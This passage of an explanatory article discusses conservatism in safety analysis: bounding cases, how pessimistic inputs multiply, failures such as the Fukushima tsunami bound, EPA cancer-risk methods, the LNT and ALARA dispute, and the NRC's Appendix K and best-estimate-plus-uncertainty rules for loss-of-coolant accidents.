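# Conservatism in Safety Analysis: Pessimistic Assumptions and Bounding Cases

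## How can a pessimistic assumption show that something is safe?

Conservatism in safety analysis means choosing models, data or assumptions that should make a calculated result more pessimistic than a realistic one. Engineers use it when they must decide whether a plant is acceptable without knowing exactly how it would behave in an accident. They assume that a container holds more radioactive material than it probably does, or that a filter works less well than it probably would, and then check whether the resulting dose is still below the limit. The practice is strongest in nuclear licensing and cancer risk regulation.

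Such calculations are normally part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Every licensed nuclear site in Britain needs one, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge whether it is adequate. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), which British nuclear operators wrote for the people who draft these documents, advises on how pessimistic to be. It gives the example of an accident that exposes a worker to radiation. The best estimate of the dose, calculated as realistically as possible, is 15 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose), and the conservative figure is 60 mSv.

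"Best estimate" can mean the mean, the median or the most likely value. Many quantities in nuclear work have a long upper tail, and for these the three values can differ widely; the most likely value may be well below the mean. The Safety Case Forum prefers the mean because it increases as the tail lengthens, so greater uncertainty raises the estimate.

A worst case is at least as bad as any other credible case, and it is usually more extreme than a conservative one. A bounding case is a single analysed case chosen to be at least as bad as every case in a group, so showing that it is acceptable shows that the whole group is. Reactor vendors depend on bounding cases to limit how many cases they must analyse. GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 15.5* (2025), part of the safety report for a small reactor, covers only bounding reactor faults at power and one bounding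 fuel-handling accident.

Conservatism is compulsory in only part of a safety case, the design basis analysis, where engineers take a fixed set of accidents and show that the plant withstands each one. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of the principles its inspectors apply, sets out how pessimistic the assumptions should be. The analyst assumes the worst single failure anywhere in the safety equipment, along with the worst set of maintenance outages and the worst starting state that the rules allow. The analyst also takes no credit for equipment outside the safety systems where it would reduce the consequences. ONR put the draft out for consultation in July and plans to publish the final text by the end of the year.

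In probabilistic safety analysis, by contrast, engineers estimate how often accidents happen and how bad they are, and ONR expects them to use best estimates as far as possible. Inspectors compare the results against risk levels based on industrial data, so a conservative estimate would not be comparable with them. The Safety Case Forum also warns that if some elements of the analysis are conservative and the rest realistic, analysts may misjudge which risks are the highest. Even design basis analysis normally uses a best estimate for the frequency of the fault that starts an accident, except for natural hazards, where data on the most extreme events are poor.

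### The bounding argument

Write the harm from an accident as a function f of inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. For a release of radioactive dust, the harm is the dose to a worker, and the inputs might be the activity in the container, the fraction that becomes airborne, the fraction that gets past the filters and the amount the worker breathes in. Nobody knows the true values. Suppose, though, that the harm never falls when an input rises, and that for each input the analyst can name a value uᵢ that the true value does not exceed. Now replace the true values one at a time:

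f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) ≤ f(u₁, x₂, …, xₙ) ≤ f(u₁, u₂, …, xₙ) ≤ … ≤ f(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Replacing the true inputs x with the pessimistic inputs u cannot lower the result, so f(x) ≤ f(u). If f(u) lies below the acceptance criterion, the limit that the calculated result must not exceed, the real harm does too. The analyst can then show that the dose is acceptable without knowing its true value.

Three conditions carry the proof:

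1. No input is missing. An influence that the analyst has left out of f has no bound.
2. Each input moves in the harmful direction. For a protective quantity, such as the efficiency of a filter, that direction is down.
3. Each bound holds, so that the true value really is no worse than the assumed one.

The algebra requires every bound to hold, which only a true worst case guarantees. In practice, a conservative value is often a high percentile, which real values sometimes exceed. ONR wants design basis calculations to be "conservative without being overly pessimistic", which means accepting a bound that very probably holds instead of one that certainly does.

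A dose calculated from pessimistic assumptions is an upper bound, not an estimate. ONR states in its guide to design basis analysis that "risk is not quantified". If an analyst calculates a dose of 19 mSv against a threshold of 20 using considerable and demonstrable conservatism, the real value is more likely to be near 1.9 mSv or even 0.19, according to the Safety Case Forum. For the same reason, upper bounds do not rank hazards. A plant with an upper bound of 10 mSv may be more dangerous than one with an upper bound of 19 if its analysts used less pessimistic inputs.

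A pessimistic estimate above the limit does not show that something is unsafe. The Safety Case Forum describes a store of self-heating radioactive packages cooled by a ventilation system. The safety team asked specialists whether the packages might release material if the ventilation failed. Four weeks later, after minimal analysis, the specialists replied that they could not prove a release impossible, so the team assumed one. After several weeks of analysis, the team found that the store could not meet its criteria without an extra fan on a separate electricity supply with its own generator, and even then the assessed risk was uncomfortably high. Nobody went back to the specialists until that point. They had not modelled heat loss by conduction, and they had let the temperature rise more or less indefinitely. A fuller calculation showed that no release could reasonably occur, so the team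 had mistaken a result of the assumptions for a problem with the store.

### Uncertainty and convenience

The Safety Case Forum gives two reasons for being conservative, and the first is uncertainty. Sometimes there are no statistics from which to pick a percentile. One store held old waste drums of little known history. People believed that the drums contained uranium, and a sample from a leaking one supported this and showed no trace of plutonium. Yet a radiation monitor had given significant plutonium readings for every drum, including the leaking one, possibly because uranium can cause false readings on that type of monitor. The difference matters because a gram of plutonium delivers roughly the same internal dose as a million grams of uranium. Assuming uranium may well be defensible for the leaking drum. But staff could not easily sample the others, and the Forum thinks that taking their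 plutonium readings at face value is probably the only justifiable course, even though this makes the safety case harder to make.

The other reason is convenience. A site may own many sealed sources (capsules of radioactive material) of differing strength. An analyst can assume they are all as strong as the strongest and write one bounding case instead of perhaps dozens. The Safety Case Forum recommends this as long as it does not require onerous precautions for the weaker sources.

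The distinction matters when somebody later wants to relax an assumption. Dropping a conservatism adopted for convenience only makes the analysis more complicated, whereas dropping one that covers a real uncertainty removes protection. Analysts often fail to record which kind each assumption was. A shortcut that seemed harmless at the start may then turn out to push a result over a limit, and somebody has to search the whole assessment to find it.

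### Which value is the conservative one?

Good data do not settle how pessimistic to be. The Safety Case Forum reports the radioactivity of 10,000 consignments of waste, in gigabecquerels (GBq, billions of radioactive decays per second). The mean is 0.3 GBq and the highest value so far is 29, about a hundred times the mean. Take an accident in which a container at the 99th percentile would give a worker 19 mSv. The dose is proportional to the activity, so the other values follow:

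| Value chosen for the container | Activity (GBq) | Dose to worker (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 90th percentile | 2.0 | 11 |
| 99th percentile | 3.4 | 19 |
| Highest to date | 29 | about 160 |

Operators are required to put an accident of ordinary frequency through design basis analysis only if the dose is above the threshold of 20 mSv. That dose carries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, at the Safety Case Forum's conversion rate of 0.05 deaths per sievert. The choice of one input therefore decides whether the accident gets that analysis.

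Each choice has a weakness. The mean is defensible only if the rest of the calculation is conservative enough to compensate, and it may rise as new waste arrives. The highest value to date may not be the worst case, because the next sampling campaign could find a higher one. The 99th percentile is more than eleven times the mean, but it still underestimates one consignment in a hundred. In a population of 10,000, that is 100 consignments, the worst of which would deliver eight times the threshold dose.

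The Safety Case Forum suggests treating the top 1 percent of containers as a separate bounding case instead of using one number for the whole store. If staff know which containers these are, they can handle them with an extra safety measure that would be impracticable for the whole store. If they do not know, the analyst can still take into account how rare such containers are. If the accident happens once in 50 years, it involves a container from the top 1 percent about once in 5,000 years, and ONR's threshold for faults that rare is 200 mSv. The 160 mSv case passes, and would still pass for a container holding up to about 36 GBq. The other 99 percent pass at 19 mSv or less.

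Dividing the waste into classes can be abused. If an operator divides it into a hundred classes, an accident involving any one class becomes so rare that almost anything can pass. ONR therefore tells its inspectors that operators should not subdivide similar accidents to evade the requirement for safety measures. A single division based on a real feature of the waste, such as its long tail, is much easier to defend than a series of divisions chosen to fit the thresholds.

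### When a condition fails

Two fires broke out in a nuclear facility within ten years. The person who wrote its safety case knew about both, argued that fires would not happen again because the operator had taken steps to prevent them, and then assumed a fire frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. The Safety Case Forum presents this as a failure to learn from experience. The record suggests about one fire every five years, which is 2,000 times the assumed rate. For the assumed rate to be right, the new precautions would have had to remove 99.95 percent of the fire risk. If they addressed only the causes of the first two fires, they could not have done this, because other causes remained. The calculation was missing inputs, and the resulting frequency was too low even for a best estimate.

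Pushing an input in the wrong direction is a subtler error, because the pessimistic direction can depend on which accident the analyst is considering. At another plant, a tank held radioactive liquor that generates its own heat. Designers sized the cooling for the hottest liquor the tank might hold and installed four coils. In operation the liquor became too cold, so the operators mothballed two coils, ran the other two at low flow and wrote an instruction for bringing a mothballed coil back into service. Nobody seems to have considered that an idle coil might leak. Liquor could then have filled the coil and flowed out past the shielding when someone reopened it. A periodic safety review eventually identified the danger, and the operator withdrew the instruction before any unusual dose rates occurred.

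Assuming a high heat load is pessimistic for overheating but optimistic for overcooling. No single value bounds both, so the designers needed two bounding cases, one at each end of the range. Instead, they had a large margin against the accident they were thinking about, and the equipment that provided this margin created a different accident.

The best-known bound that failed is the tsunami height assumed for Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese nuclear plant that the sea flooded on 11 March 2011. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, traces the history of the figure. The original designers assumed a maximum flood level of 3.1 metres above sea level, the height observed at a nearby port after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. Seawalls at the site could stop a tsunami of 5.5 metres. In 2009 the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, raised its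 estimate to 6.1 metres and lifted some pump motors to match. The seawalls stopped the first wave in 2011, which ran up to 4 or 5 metres, but the second arrived about ten minutes later and reached 14 to 15 metres. Five of the six reactor units lost all AC power, and the fuel in three of them melted.

Like the highest waste consignment to date, the 3.1 metre figure was only the largest value in a short record. That record showed no tsunami source off the site, so the designers assumed none. Common practice in the 1960s and 1970s was to take the largest known earthquake in the region, increase it, and place it as close to the site as possible, because a short record may not contain the maximum. According to the IAEA, the earthquake assessment for the first two units did not include that increase. Earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, in similar geological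 settings, but Japanese seismologists did not agree that one could happen off their coast.

TEPCO also had a better estimate, from a trial calculation it ran between 2007 and 2009 that did not rely only on local history. The calculation assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima and gave a wave of around 15 metres. TEPCO asked a professional society to review the method, took no interim precautions, and was still waiting for the review when the tsunami arrived. It is hard to blame this on the logic of bounding, which shows only what follows if a bound holds. People have to judge whether the bound is still credible by reopening the assumption when new evidence comes in, and Japan had no rule at the time that required them to. In Britain, ONR (2014) revised its assessment principles after a review of the accident, although its chief inspector had found no significant gaps in the earlier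 edition.

### Cliff edges and spent conservatism

The earthquake also exceeded its bound that day, shaking the ground under most of the reactors significantly harder than the designers had estimated. Yet the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had caused notable damage to safety equipment. It credits the conservative way in which Japan designed and built its plants against earthquakes, which left a safety margin, the gap between the design load and the load at which equipment fails. There was no comparable margin against flooding. Some of the emergency generators survived the water, but it wrecked their switchgear, which was in a basement.

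Engineers call it a cliff-edge effect when a small change in conditions suddenly makes the outcome much worse. Where harm rises smoothly, an input that exceeds its bound by 5 percent produces a result slightly above the calculated maximum, and the margin may absorb the difference. Beyond a cliff edge, the calculated maximum no longer indicates how bad the result could be. The Safety Case Forum expects a building to degrade gradually in an earthquake slightly larger than the one it was designed for, whereas a tsunami slightly higher than the wall could be catastrophic.

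A cliff edge can also introduce accidents that the analysis never included. Suppose a radioactive liquid varies in strength and an analyst uses the average. The calculated dose may be somewhat too low, but that can be corrected. If the strongest liquid in the range is radioactive enough to heat itself significantly, new accident sequences become possible, and a calculation based on the average omits them altogether. ONR therefore asks operators to demonstrate that a small change in any design basis parameter does not cause a disproportionate increase in the consequences. Analysts can check this by moving the inputs somewhat past their bounds and seeing whether the result changes slightly or sharply.

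Conservatism can also be used up when reviewers rely on it more than once. Over the life of a plant, tests and inspections produce unexpected results, and the easiest response to each is that the original analysis was conservative enough to cover it. The worker whose best-estimate dose was 15 mSv had a conservative dose of 60 mSv, a margin of a factor of four. An inspection then finds that a filter lets through twice as much as analysts assumed in their best estimate. A later measurement shows 50% more material than they assumed, and a third finding doubles the time the worker would need to escape. Each change is well within the factor of four, so each reviewer can cite the same margin and close the matter. Together, the changes multiply the best-estimate dose by six, to 90 mSv, so the conservative figure of 60 mSv is now too low.

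The Safety Case Forum has seen this happen in real safety cases, and it is difficult to catch because no single decision is wrong. It advises labeling every conservatism in the document that introduces it and, wherever possible, replacing vague conservatism with a stated margin to the limit. Engineers can then subtract from that margin each time a new problem uses some of it, instead of indefinitely citing a general assurance that the analysis was pessimistic.

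## What goes wrong when pessimistic assumptions are multiplied together?

The bounding argument stays valid however pessimistic the inputs are, so the result can be far above any plausible value. It rises fastest when the inputs are multiplied together, as they are in most dose calculations. The Safety Case Forum gives the example of an airborne release for which an analyst sets three inputs each ten times worse than its best estimate: the amount of material, the fraction released and the effect of the filters. The calculated dose is then 1,000 times the best estimate.

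When analysts set each input at its 95th percentile, the value it has a 95 percent chance of not exceeding, and multiply the inputs together, the product is usually much more extreme than a 95th percentile. Few analysts intend this. They are more likely to suppose that the product is roughly a 95th percentile too.

### Five uncertain factors

Suppose a dose is the product of five independent factors, each with a log-normal distribution, which means that the factor's logarithm follows a bell curve and the factor itself has a long upper tail. Each factor has a median of 1, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of its values lie between 0.37 and 2.7. The 95th percentile of each factor is e^1.645, or about 5.2. An analyst who uses that value for all five factors gets a product of e^(5 × 1.645), or about 3,700.

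The true 95th percentile of the product is about 40. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add. The logarithm of the product therefore has a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of √5, about 2.24, so the product's 95th percentile is e^(2.24 × 1.645). The stacked figure of about 3,700 is more than 90 times higher, because a high value for one factor usually coincides with ordinary values for the others. The product would exceed 3,700 in about one in 8,500 cases. Its mean is e^(5/2), about 12.

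The gap widens quickly as factors of this kind accumulate:

| Number of factors | Product of the 95th percentiles | True 95th percentile of the product | Chance of exceeding the stacked figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 27 | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 140 | 17 | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 3,700 | 40 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 10 | 14 million | 180 | 1 in 10 million |

If the acceptance limit were 1,000, the five-factor calculation would give a result almost four times the limit, even though the real result has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it.

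All this depends on the factors being independent. If they rise and fall together, the product of their 95th percentiles is exactly the 95th percentile of the product, so multiplying them adds no excess conservatism. For example, a hotter fire might both release more dust and damage the filters. An analyst who suspects such a common cause has a much better reason to make both inputs pessimistic.

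Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, also found large differences between the stacked values and the true 95th percentiles in a fictitious accident with log-normal inputs. Jamali warns that the difference is often larger than even an expert would expect, and proposes using the mean as the standard choice for an uncertain input. In an earlier bulletin for the US National Nuclear Security Administration, Jamali gave a rule for analysts who cannot fully assess their uncertainties. According to the Safety Case Forum, the rule is to use means for nearly all the inputs and bounding values for one or two, which should give a result comparable to the true 95th percentile.

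The rule does well on the five factors above, each of which has a mean of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Multiplying four means by one 95th percentile gives 38, almost exactly the right answer. Using three means and two 95th percentiles gives 120, which is three times too high but still reasonable, at about the 98th percentile of the product.

The number of high values needed depends on how uncertain the inputs are. If the standard deviation of each logarithm is 0.5 instead of 1, the true 95th percentile of the product is 6.3. One high value gives only 3.8, which the real result would exceed about 12 percent of the time, while two give 7.5. The Safety Case Forum recommends usually using two, because some dose calculations have only a few inputs. In both examples, two high values give a result above the true 95th percentile.

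### The cost of excess

An analyst rarely knows how much conservatism has built up in a calculation. The Safety Case Forum lists a dozen elements in calculating the dose to the public from an airborne release, including the weather and the size of the particles people breathe in. Many include some conservatism, and most of it is hard to quantify. One British licensee routinely calculated both a worst-case and a best-estimate dose, and for internal doses the two differed by a factor of about 200. The licensee then reviewed the best estimate and found that it also contained many conservatisms and was already conservative enough. The worst-case internal doses were therefore more than 200 times realistic ones. Case studies of two non-reactor nuclear facilities also showed that conservative estimates could leave excess margins of a factor of ten or more.

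Overly pessimistic figures lead people to build or plan equipment they don't need. At one plant, analysts overestimated the dose rate from fuel on a ramp, and the operator installed an interlock to keep the door to the area locked whenever it detected dangerous gamma radiation. When staff brought fuel up the ramp to test the interlock, the door still opened. The interlock was working properly, but the dose rate was too low to trip it or to be of any real concern. At another site, planners thought they needed a robot to move packages out of a store because they had based the workers' doses on the most radioactive package. The dose to a worker who moves many packages depends mainly on the average package. Once the planners looked at the distribution of radioactivity across all the packages, they found that people could do the work safely by hand, and the site got its security improvement significantly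 earlier.

The store of self-heating packages would have needed an extra fan, and its operators faced strict instructions, awkward restrictions on fan maintenance and a new emergency procedure to practise every year. All of these measures were meant to prevent a release that could not reasonably happen.

Excess conservatism can also increase the real danger. Safety equipment needs inspection and testing, and the Safety Case Forum points out that workers may receive significant doses over the years from maintaining equipment that guards against an exaggerated accident. A complicated safety case can delay the decommissioning of an old plant, which prolongs the hazard.

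### Cancer risks and expected values

American regulators built longer chains of pessimistic assumptions to estimate the risks of cancer-causing chemicals. *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), by the Harvard policy scholars Nichols and Zeckhauser, goes through the method of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) step by step.

The EPA first estimated emissions, often assuming that factories ran at full capacity, though few did. For exposure, it calculated a "maximum individual risk" for somebody who spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It then converted exposure into a risk of cancer, usually using data from animal experiments. It used the most sensitive strain and counted benign tumors along with malignant ones. It also scaled doses from animals to humans by surface area instead of weight, which raises the estimate about 13-fold for mice and sixfold for rats.

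The largest uncertainty came from the last step, in which the EPA extrapolated from the very high doses given to animals to the far lower doses that people receive. It generally assumed that risk is proportional to dose at low levels, which can give estimates hundreds or thousands of times higher than those from other models fitted to the same data. It also used the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the slope of the dose-response line, which typically doubled or tripled the result.

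An assessor could defend most of these assumptions individually. But when five independent factors are multiplied together, each set at twice its expected value, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, decision analysts tried two alternatives for each of three factors and obtained risk estimates that differed by up to a factor of 35,000. Following the EPA's procedures would have produced the highest estimate.

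Nichols and Zeckhauser object more to how unevenly risks are exaggerated than to how much. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator who bans B and allows A has made people less safe, especially if manufacturers replace B with A.

Estimating one risk more pessimistically than another biases a comparison between them, as happened with gasoline in 1985. When the EPA tightened its limit on lead, critics objected that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, a carcinogen. The EPA had estimated the risk of benzene by extrapolating from heavily exposed workers down to concentrations more than 1,000 times lower. For lead, it counted only effects that researchers had documented at or near current exposures. Its heart disease estimate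 covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the study linking lead to blood pressure had found a statistically significant result only for men, and the best data on cardiovascular risk came from white men of those ages. Despite this heavy bias against benzene, lead still came out far worse. The tighter limit might prevent 5,000 deaths a year, while benzene at service stations was estimated to cause fewer than four cancers a year. Further analysis also suggested that less lead would mean less benzene overall, because leaded fuel was disabling catalytic converters.

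Their remedy is to base decisions on the expected value, which is the average of the possible risks weighted by their likelihood. If there is a 90 percent chance that a chemical causes 1 cancer per 100,000 people and a 10 percent chance that it causes 10, the expected value is 1.9 cancers per 100,000. That is about a fifth of the upper bound and nearly twice the most likely figure.

Using upper bounds can make the smaller of two risks look larger. For example, chemical A carries a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, while chemical B has a 95 percent chance of being harmless and a 5 percent chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. An agency that uses upper bounds would treat B as ten times worse. But 5 percent of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 20,000, so a person exposed to B is half as likely to get cancer as someone exposed to A. Aversion to risk does not change this, because the possible outcomes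 are the same for both chemicals, cancer or no cancer. A society that especially fears cancer or large disasters can spend more on preventing them without inflating the probabilities.

The source of the 5 percent is the weak point. Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that nobody can objectively say how likely the competing models of low-dose risk are to be right, and they fall back on asking a number of experts for their subjective probabilities. The expected value therefore rests on judgment too, for the steps that contribute most of the uncertainty.

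### A defense of caution

In 1989 Adam Finkel, of the research institute Resources for the Future, replied to this criticism. Finkel accepts that uneven conservatism distorts priorities. If an assessor always assumes that somebody lives at the factory fence, the estimate may be nearly right for one factory and absurd for another with no neighbors. Finkel wants regulators to give up simple assumptions like this one, which reliable data could easily refute, but keep those that protect against a shortage of data. A baseball player with one hit in his first 20 attempts may still be able to bat well. Similarly, 5 tumors in 50 rats suggest a 10 percent risk but are weak evidence against a higher one. Finkel thinks the true risk could be several times higher. That is a little strong, because the 95 percent upper limit for that result is about 20 percent, though allowing for a doubling is modest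 with such a small experiment.

A more far-reaching objection is that when a distribution has a long upper tail, unlikely values can be large enough to dominate the average. This is so even though critics are right that a stacked estimate is very unlikely to be too low. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the mean level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per liter, yet only about 20 percent of homes exceeded it. Similarly, the mean of 12 in the five-factor example is twelve times the median, and only about 13 percent of results exceed the mean. Anyone who uses expected values therefore has to accept estimates that look pessimistic compared with the typical case. This does not justify full stacking, though, because the stacked estimate of 3,700 is about 300 times the mean.

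Assessors also leave out factors that can increase risk. They commonly ignored indirect exposures, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from hot shower water, though these often outweigh the direct ones. They also assumed that people are all equally susceptible to carcinogens, like inbred laboratory rats. Finkel argues that some of the apparent excess may be needed to cover these gaps. He may be right, but nobody designed the excess to match them, and an assessor cannot tell from the total whether it covers a particular omission.

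Researchers had some evidence on whether the estimates were too high. Finkel cites Harvard researchers who found that the assumption of proportional risk was not overly conservative on average, and that for many chemicals the best-fitting curve was steeper at low doses than at high ones. Other studies found that models of how pollution spreads often underestimated concentrations. The most direct test compares predictions based on animal studies with cancers in people. Only about two dozen substances had good enough data for this, but for those substances one research group found that the conservative methods agreed fairly well, on average, with the human results.

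This is the best evidence against the claim that regulators were consistently exaggerating risks. It is weaker support for any particular estimate, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since researchers are more likely to have good human data on a substance if it is potent enough to cause a detectable number of cancers. On the other hand, Finkel cautions that the human figures mostly come from small groups of relatively healthy workers and may understate the danger to everyone else.

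Finkel says that regulators who use best estimates will still frequently rank uncertain risks in the wrong order, and that choosing a central value is itself a judgment about how bad overestimating and underestimating the risk would each be. Finkel prefers to publish the whole range of possible risks with their probabilities, and then to choose openly how cautious to be. For methylene chloride, a solvent once common in decaffeinating coffee, the EPA had cut its estimate of potency by a factor of nine. Government researchers who analyzed the uncertainty found that a true 95th percentile would have been 1.5 times higher than the estimate before the cut. Nichols and Zeckhauser also want assessors to report ranges and probabilities, so their remaining disagreement with Finkel is about which value in the range regulators should use.

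### Low doses of radiation

The same dispute is now under way over radiation. Regulators generally use the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose, down to zero. At a rate of 0.05 deaths per sievert, a dose of 1 mSv to each of a million people would cause 50 deaths. Under LNT, every dose reduction prevents some harm, so operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the legal limits.

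Nobody has been able to check the linear no-threshold (LNT) model at the doses that matter most. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, the risk of solid cancers is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays (equivalent to 100 mSv for gamma rays). Below that, any effect is too small to distinguish from ordinary cancers, which kill about 20 percent of Americans. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledged this when it last overhauled its radiation rules in 1991, and it adopted LNT as a matter of policy because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold.

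President Trump criticized that policy in May 2025 in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The order says that models like LNT lack a "sound scientific basis" and that minimizing trivial risks ignores harms such as air pollution from other energy sources. It instructed the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. It would keep LNT, but in a narrower role. The NRC found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. The basic dose limits for workers and the public would also stay, but workers could exceed some annual limits if they stayed within a multi-year limit,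 and the NRC could grant case-by-case exceptions to the public limit. The rule would replace ALARA with a requirement that operators take specified precautions, which become stricter as doses approach the limits.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its case against ALARA mainly on how people have applied it. In 2021, the NRC rejected three petitions against LNT, whose demands included dropping ALARA, and explained that ALARA requires reasonable efforts, not the lowest possible dose. It stands by that description, but now says that ALARA gives no clear point at which to stop and that companies generally spend more to avoid a given dose than is worthwhile under the NRC's own guidance. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026) that the agency was removing "unnecessary ambiguity" and not lowering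 the safety standard. Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research center, had gone further and recommended higher dose limits as well. The NRC expects the whole proposed rule to save the industry about $9.5 million a year.

Critics worry about the gap between actual doses and the limits. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people near nuclear sites could receive more radiation than they do now. For workers, the gap is large. The main American limit is 50 mSv a year, while the International Commission on Radiological Protection has recommended an average of 20 mSv since the early 1990s. A worker who received 50 mSv every year for 40 years would accumulate 2 sieverts and, under LNT, have about a 10 percent risk of a fatal cancer from it. ALARA is the rule that obliges employers to keep doses well below the limit.

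Doubts about LNT do not by themselves justify dropping ALARA. If an expert gives a 50 percent chance that LNT is right and a 50 percent chance that low doses do no harm, the expected risk is half what LNT predicts but still proportional to dose. By Nichols and Zeckhauser's reasoning, a regulator should then spend half as much to avoid each millisievert. Only near certainty that a threshold exists, or evidence that low doses are beneficial, would bring that spending close to zero, and in 2021 the NRC found no compelling evidence of a benefit. The complaint that companies overspend is a stronger argument, but a fixed limit on the cost of avoiding each unit of dose would also address overspending.

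The Energy Department, which sets the rules for its own nuclear sites, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC took comments on its proposal until August 31. The executive order had set a November 23 deadline for the final rules. The NRC has completed some of them, but as of early December it had not issued the one on radiation protection.

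## Can a realistic calculation with stated uncertainty replace pessimistic assumptions?

Most attempts to replace pessimistic assumptions this way concern one accident, the loss of cooling water from a reactor. When a large pipe breaks in a pressurized water reactor, much of the very hot water inside flashes to steam and rushes out through the break, a stage called blowdown. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which gets hotter until fresh water reaches it. Emergency tanks and pumps inject this water, which refills the vessel and rises through the core, a stage called reflood.

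The fuel sits in thin zirconium alloy tubes called cladding. Very hot cladding reacts with steam, which releases more heat, produces hydrogen and makes the metal brittle. The American limits are in 10 CFR 50.46, the federal regulation on emergency cooling of reactor cores. The calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2200°F (1204°C) anywhere. Oxidation may consume at most 17 percent of the cladding's thickness, and the regulation also limits hydrogen production. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must last as long as the decay heat requires. Regulators developed the temperature and oxidation limits as surrogates for that coolable shape, according to Idaho National Laboratory's history, *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* (2026).

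### The prescribed calculation

When these limits took effect in 1974, nobody could predict with much confidence how well an emergency core cooling system (ECCS) would work. Regulators therefore also prescribed the method of calculation, in *Appendix K to Part 50—ECCS Evaluation Models*. The NRC counts about 40 required and acceptable features in it.

Analysts must take the decay heat from a 1971 draft standard, assuming the reactor has been operating for an infinite time, and add 20 percent. They normally assume that the reactor was at 102 percent of its licensed power when the pipe broke, to allow for instrument error. During blowdown, escaping steam can sweep emergency water out through the break before it reaches the core, so analysts must subtract all the water injected in that period. Once a spot on a fuel rod has become too hot for efficient boiling, they may not assume that efficient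 boiling resumes there during blowdown, even if the calculated conditions would allow it.

In an Appendix K calculation, the analyst deliberately leaves out cooling that would probably occur and adds heat that probably would not, so the result is not a prediction. Kessler and Fader (1977), of the reactor vendor Combustion Engineering, compared this method with a more realistic calculation for one of the company's designs. They set the power so that the Appendix K method gave a peak cladding temperature of about 2200°F. At the same power, their realistic model gave a peak 980°F lower, too cool for the cladding to oxidize or burst.

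Only part of that gap comes from better physics. Kessler and Fader also relaxed the assumption that the pipe breaks completely and assumed that all the active safety systems worked, so their accident was milder. Another early study kept more closely to the physics. Its analysts removed five Appendix K assumptions one at a time, including those on decay heat and lost emergency water. The peak temperature during reflood fell by about 700°F, but the peak during blowdown hardly changed.

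### The 1988 revision

In 1983 the NRC began letting companies use statistics to relax any pessimistic assumptions that Appendix K did not require, as it records in *Item C-4*. In 1988 it also began allowing companies to calculate the accident realistically, an approach called best estimate plus uncertainty (BEPU). A company had to test its model against experiments, estimate the uncertainty and show a "high level of probability" of staying within the limits. The NRC considers the 95th percentile high enough. The limits did not change, and companies could keep using Appendix K.

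The NRC gave its reasons in the Federal Register (1988). Research had shown that real temperatures would be far below the Appendix K figures, and the overestimate was restricting how some plants operated. Raising a plant's power by 5 percent would save between $18 million and $127 million, depending on the plant.

One critic objected that the change was illegal because its only basis was saving money, and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC replied that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and should shrink as uncertainty shrinks, and that money spent on needless margin could improve safety elsewhere. The agency conceded that plants might end up with less emergency cooling capacity, but judged large breaks so rare that the choice of method would hardly affect public risk. This defense is reasonable, but it also implies that neither method is much use for judging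 how dangerous a plant is overall.

The NRC was more careful about margins that companies were already using, and its rules make it much harder to count the same margin twice. An approved heat-transfer formula, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, had turned out to overstate cooling under some conditions. Companies could keep it in existing models because the rest of the calculation was so pessimistic. But if they changed a model in ways that cut the calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more, they had to stop using the formula wherever it overstated cooling. They also had to report errors and changes within 30 days if the effects on the peak added up to more than 50°F, ignoring sign, so errors of +40°F and −40°F count as 80°F, not zero.

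### The NRC's demonstration

The NRC also needed to show that somebody could actually quantify the uncertainty. Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988), in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, describe the method it developed, called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU). It has 14 steps:

- Steps 1 to 3: choose an accident and a plant, then have experts rank the physical processes by their effect on the result. Quantifying all of them would cost too much.
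- Steps 4 to 6: freeze one version of the computer code, so that later changes cannot affect the conclusions. Gather its documentation and check that it can model the important processes.
- Steps 7 to 10: choose experiments, divide the plant model into cells, and use the same scheme to simulate the experiments. Measure the code's errors and check whether they change between small test rigs and full-size equipment.
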